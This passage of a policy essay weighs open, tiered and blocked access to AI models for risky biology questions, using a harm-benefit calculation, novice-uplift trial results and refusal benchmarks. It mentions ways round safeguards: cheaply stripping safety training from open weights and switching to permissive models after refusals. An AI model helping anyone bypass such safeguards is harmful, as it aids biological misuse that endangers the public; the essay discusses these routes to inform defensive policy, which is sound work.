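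The calculation supports this refusal if very few people have a legitimate need for the material. With 50 legitimate users instead of 10,000, and the other values unchanged, tiered access is better than blocking only when H is below 425. The most dangerous questions probably have few legitimate users and a high H, so blocking is the better policy for them even if the owner's checks are good.

There is no comparable evidence on the false acceptance rate. BioTIER lists shared credentials, fake identities and the difficulty of verifying intent as unsolved problems. The upper limit on H depends heavily on the 5% used in the example, which has no empirical basis.

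### Evidence on harm

The largest public laboratory trial suggests that chatbots from mid-2025 gave beginners modest help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models without safety classifiers. Both groups worked without instruction for eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

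This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers estimated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

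The conditions were easier than an attacker's in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to AI never gave it an image of their work. A more practised user might have got more out of the same models.

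The trial's results are compatible with opening the resource, using tiered access or blocking everyone. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 times, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. Suppose a malicious beginner has a one in 100,000 chance of causing the $10 trillion pandemic without AI. If AI multiplies this chance by 1.32, H is 3,200 and tiered access is the best policy in the example. If AI multiplies it by 2.35, H is 13,500, and the owner should use tiered access if the checks are good and block everyone if half of the malicious users would pass. If AI multiplies it by 0.69, the attacker is less likely to succeed with AI than without it, so the owner should open the resource.

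AI models have also improved since the trial, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. BioTIER summarises developers' conclusions about their own newer models. In May 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known kinds of biological weapon, but that it did not reach the company's threshold for helping experts create new ones. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 in its High category for biology, and Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the level it considers critical.

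These assessments are a reason for caution, but they do not provide a value for H. Each company sets its own thresholds, and failing to rule out a danger does not measure its size. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help beginners make weapons.

AI seems to help beginners more with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than beginners with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks. The figure comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which recruited just 10 people without a scientific or technical background and 47 with one, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. If physical work is what holds beginners back, H for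 a chatbot will rise as automated laboratories take over more of it, unless DNA suppliers and cloud laboratories check their customers carefully.

H also depends on what else is available, and in biology much is already available. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 57 of the highest-performing biological AI tools. It found that 23% (about 13 tools) had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those (about eight) were fully open source. It found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how easily people could get it. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study that found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools.

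### The case for opening to everyone

Open access is the best policy when H is small, and the availability of open models can reduce H. Someone whom OpenAI or Anthropic rejects can use DeepSeek-V3.1 instead, which answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 risky questions. A company that restricts its own model may then burden thousands of biologists without stopping any attackers.

Openness also has benefits beyond access itself. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models, but they acknowledge that open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it to neglected languages, and audit it without the developer's permission. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026), an analysis of AI in computer security, argues that if only a few organisations can run a model, outsiders can't easily check how often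 it is wrong, and the developer decides privately who benefits from it. Access to GPT-Rosalind and Mythos is similarly restricted, so few outsiders can test them on biology.

However, switching to an open model helps an attacker avoid refusals only if that model is good enough for the attack. DeepSeek-V3.1 may answer nearly every question but answer many of them badly. According to SecureBio, the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Restricting a new closed model therefore delays attackers' access to each improvement by a few months, or longer if developers of open models also add safeguards. That delay could give DNA suppliers enough time to fix a weakness in their screening.

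The argument from alternatives also becomes circular if every developer relies on it. Each can say that its release adds little harm because the others have already released something similar, and all of them then publish models that none would have published alone. BioTIER makes the converse point that if every leading model refused a dangerous question, an attacker would gain nothing by trying one after another. An owner's estimate of H should therefore include the effect of its decision on what other developers do.

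Publishing weights is also irreversible. Suppose a developer thinks H is probably 100 but might be 50,000. Opening scores 1,310 more than tiered access if H is 100 and 93,500 less if H is 50,000, so it has the higher expected score only if the chance of the larger figure is below about 1.4%. This objection applies much less strongly to a hosted service, because a developer who opens one to everyone can close it again on learning that H is high.

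Safeguards inside an open model do little to change this. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large open model for less than $200. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes a more ambitious approach, in which everyone can download the same weights but some abilities work only for users with a secret key. It estimates that building in this lock could add as little as about 5% to the cost of the initial training. Ordinary users would keep most of the benefits of open weights. But a developer could not monitor someone who had the key and their own copy of the model, and a leaked key would presumably unlock every copy. The people who receive keys would therefore need to be vetted very carefully.

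### The case for blocking everyone

A uniform block takes little work to run, treats all users alike and leaves no approved accounts to steal. It is the right policy when H is very high or when the owner cannot reliably tell malicious users from legitimate ones.

Anthropic's reported 85% cut in biology-related fallbacks and Gemini's results on BioTIER suggest that blocks can also be narrow. If classifiers keep improving, fewer people will need a verified tier.

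Even a good classifier blocks vaccine developers who ask dual-use questions. This loss is easy to overlook because blocking is scored as zero. When H is 5,000 in the example, a block gives up the 8,000 units that tiered access would have produced, and in biology some of those units would be vaccines and treatments.

A block also does not stop legitimate researchers from looking elsewhere. A virologist whom every cautious model refuses may download a permissive one and run it where nobody monitors its use. This is a good reason to block only the small class of questions that almost no researcher needs to ask, as BioTIER recommends.

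### The case for limiting capability by tier

Toh and Jain's proposal, the Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model, would give most people a less capable model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic put different safeguards on one model. National AI safety institutes or other regulators would administer the proposal's three tiers.

| Tier | Purpose | Capability | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | education and training | deliberately limited | open to everyone, including as downloadable weights |
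| AI for Exploration | research and development | substantial, but below the frontier | registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises |
| Full-Scale Frontier AI | work with the most serious consequences | at or near the frontier | vetted organisations, with full records and no public weights |

This has a security advantage, because someone who removes every safeguard from a model in the learning tier still has only a weak model. A regulator would also be less tempted than a company to relax a rule in order to keep a customer.

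A regulator would rate each AI system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of its field, and its purpose and demonstrated safety. The highest of the four ratings decides the tier:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, purpose and safety)

Suppose a university offers students a small protein-design model that never acts by itself. It might be rated 1 for purpose and safety, 1 for autonomy and 2 for capability. But Toh and Jain count biological design among the fields with serious consequences, so a regulator might rate the model 3 for its field, and that one rating would put it in the frontier tier. The students would lose access to a tool that may be no more dangerous than many that anyone can download. The NTI framework would handle this case better because it rates the tool itself instead of its field.

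Toh and Jain also express the model as equations, but these contain no experimental data, and Toh and Jain describe their curves as illustrative. The equations require access to narrow as capability, autonomy or possible consequences increase, until the risk is below a limit the regulator chooses. They have no term for the benefit to users, so a regulator who followed them could tell when access was too risky but not when a restriction did more harm than good. The simpler calculation with L and B is at least intended to identify such restrictions.

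Capability limits could deprive users of a great deal, because they affect every subject. Bengio and colleagues say at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. A classifier on a public model interrupts the small share who ask about risky biology. Reserving frontier models for vetted organisations would also take those models away from accountants, teachers and cancer researchers who never ask about dangerous viruses.

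Toh and Jain acknowledge that their approach would concentrate capability among fewer people, that weights leak, and that some developers will publish powerful models anyway. If open models are only about four months behind, the public could soon download models as capable as those in the restricted tier. Regulators would then have to raise the limits on the lower tiers several times a year, or users would leave for foreign models without those limits.

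A narrower version of the idea, close to the separate models that Wybitul considered, would avoid much of this drawback. A developer could leave only the most hazardous biological data out of its public model and train a second model with that data for vetted virologists, so the public would keep a frontier model for everything else. But much of the evidence that such filtering works comes from protein models. A general assistant is far more complex and might piece together the missing knowledge from the rest of its training.
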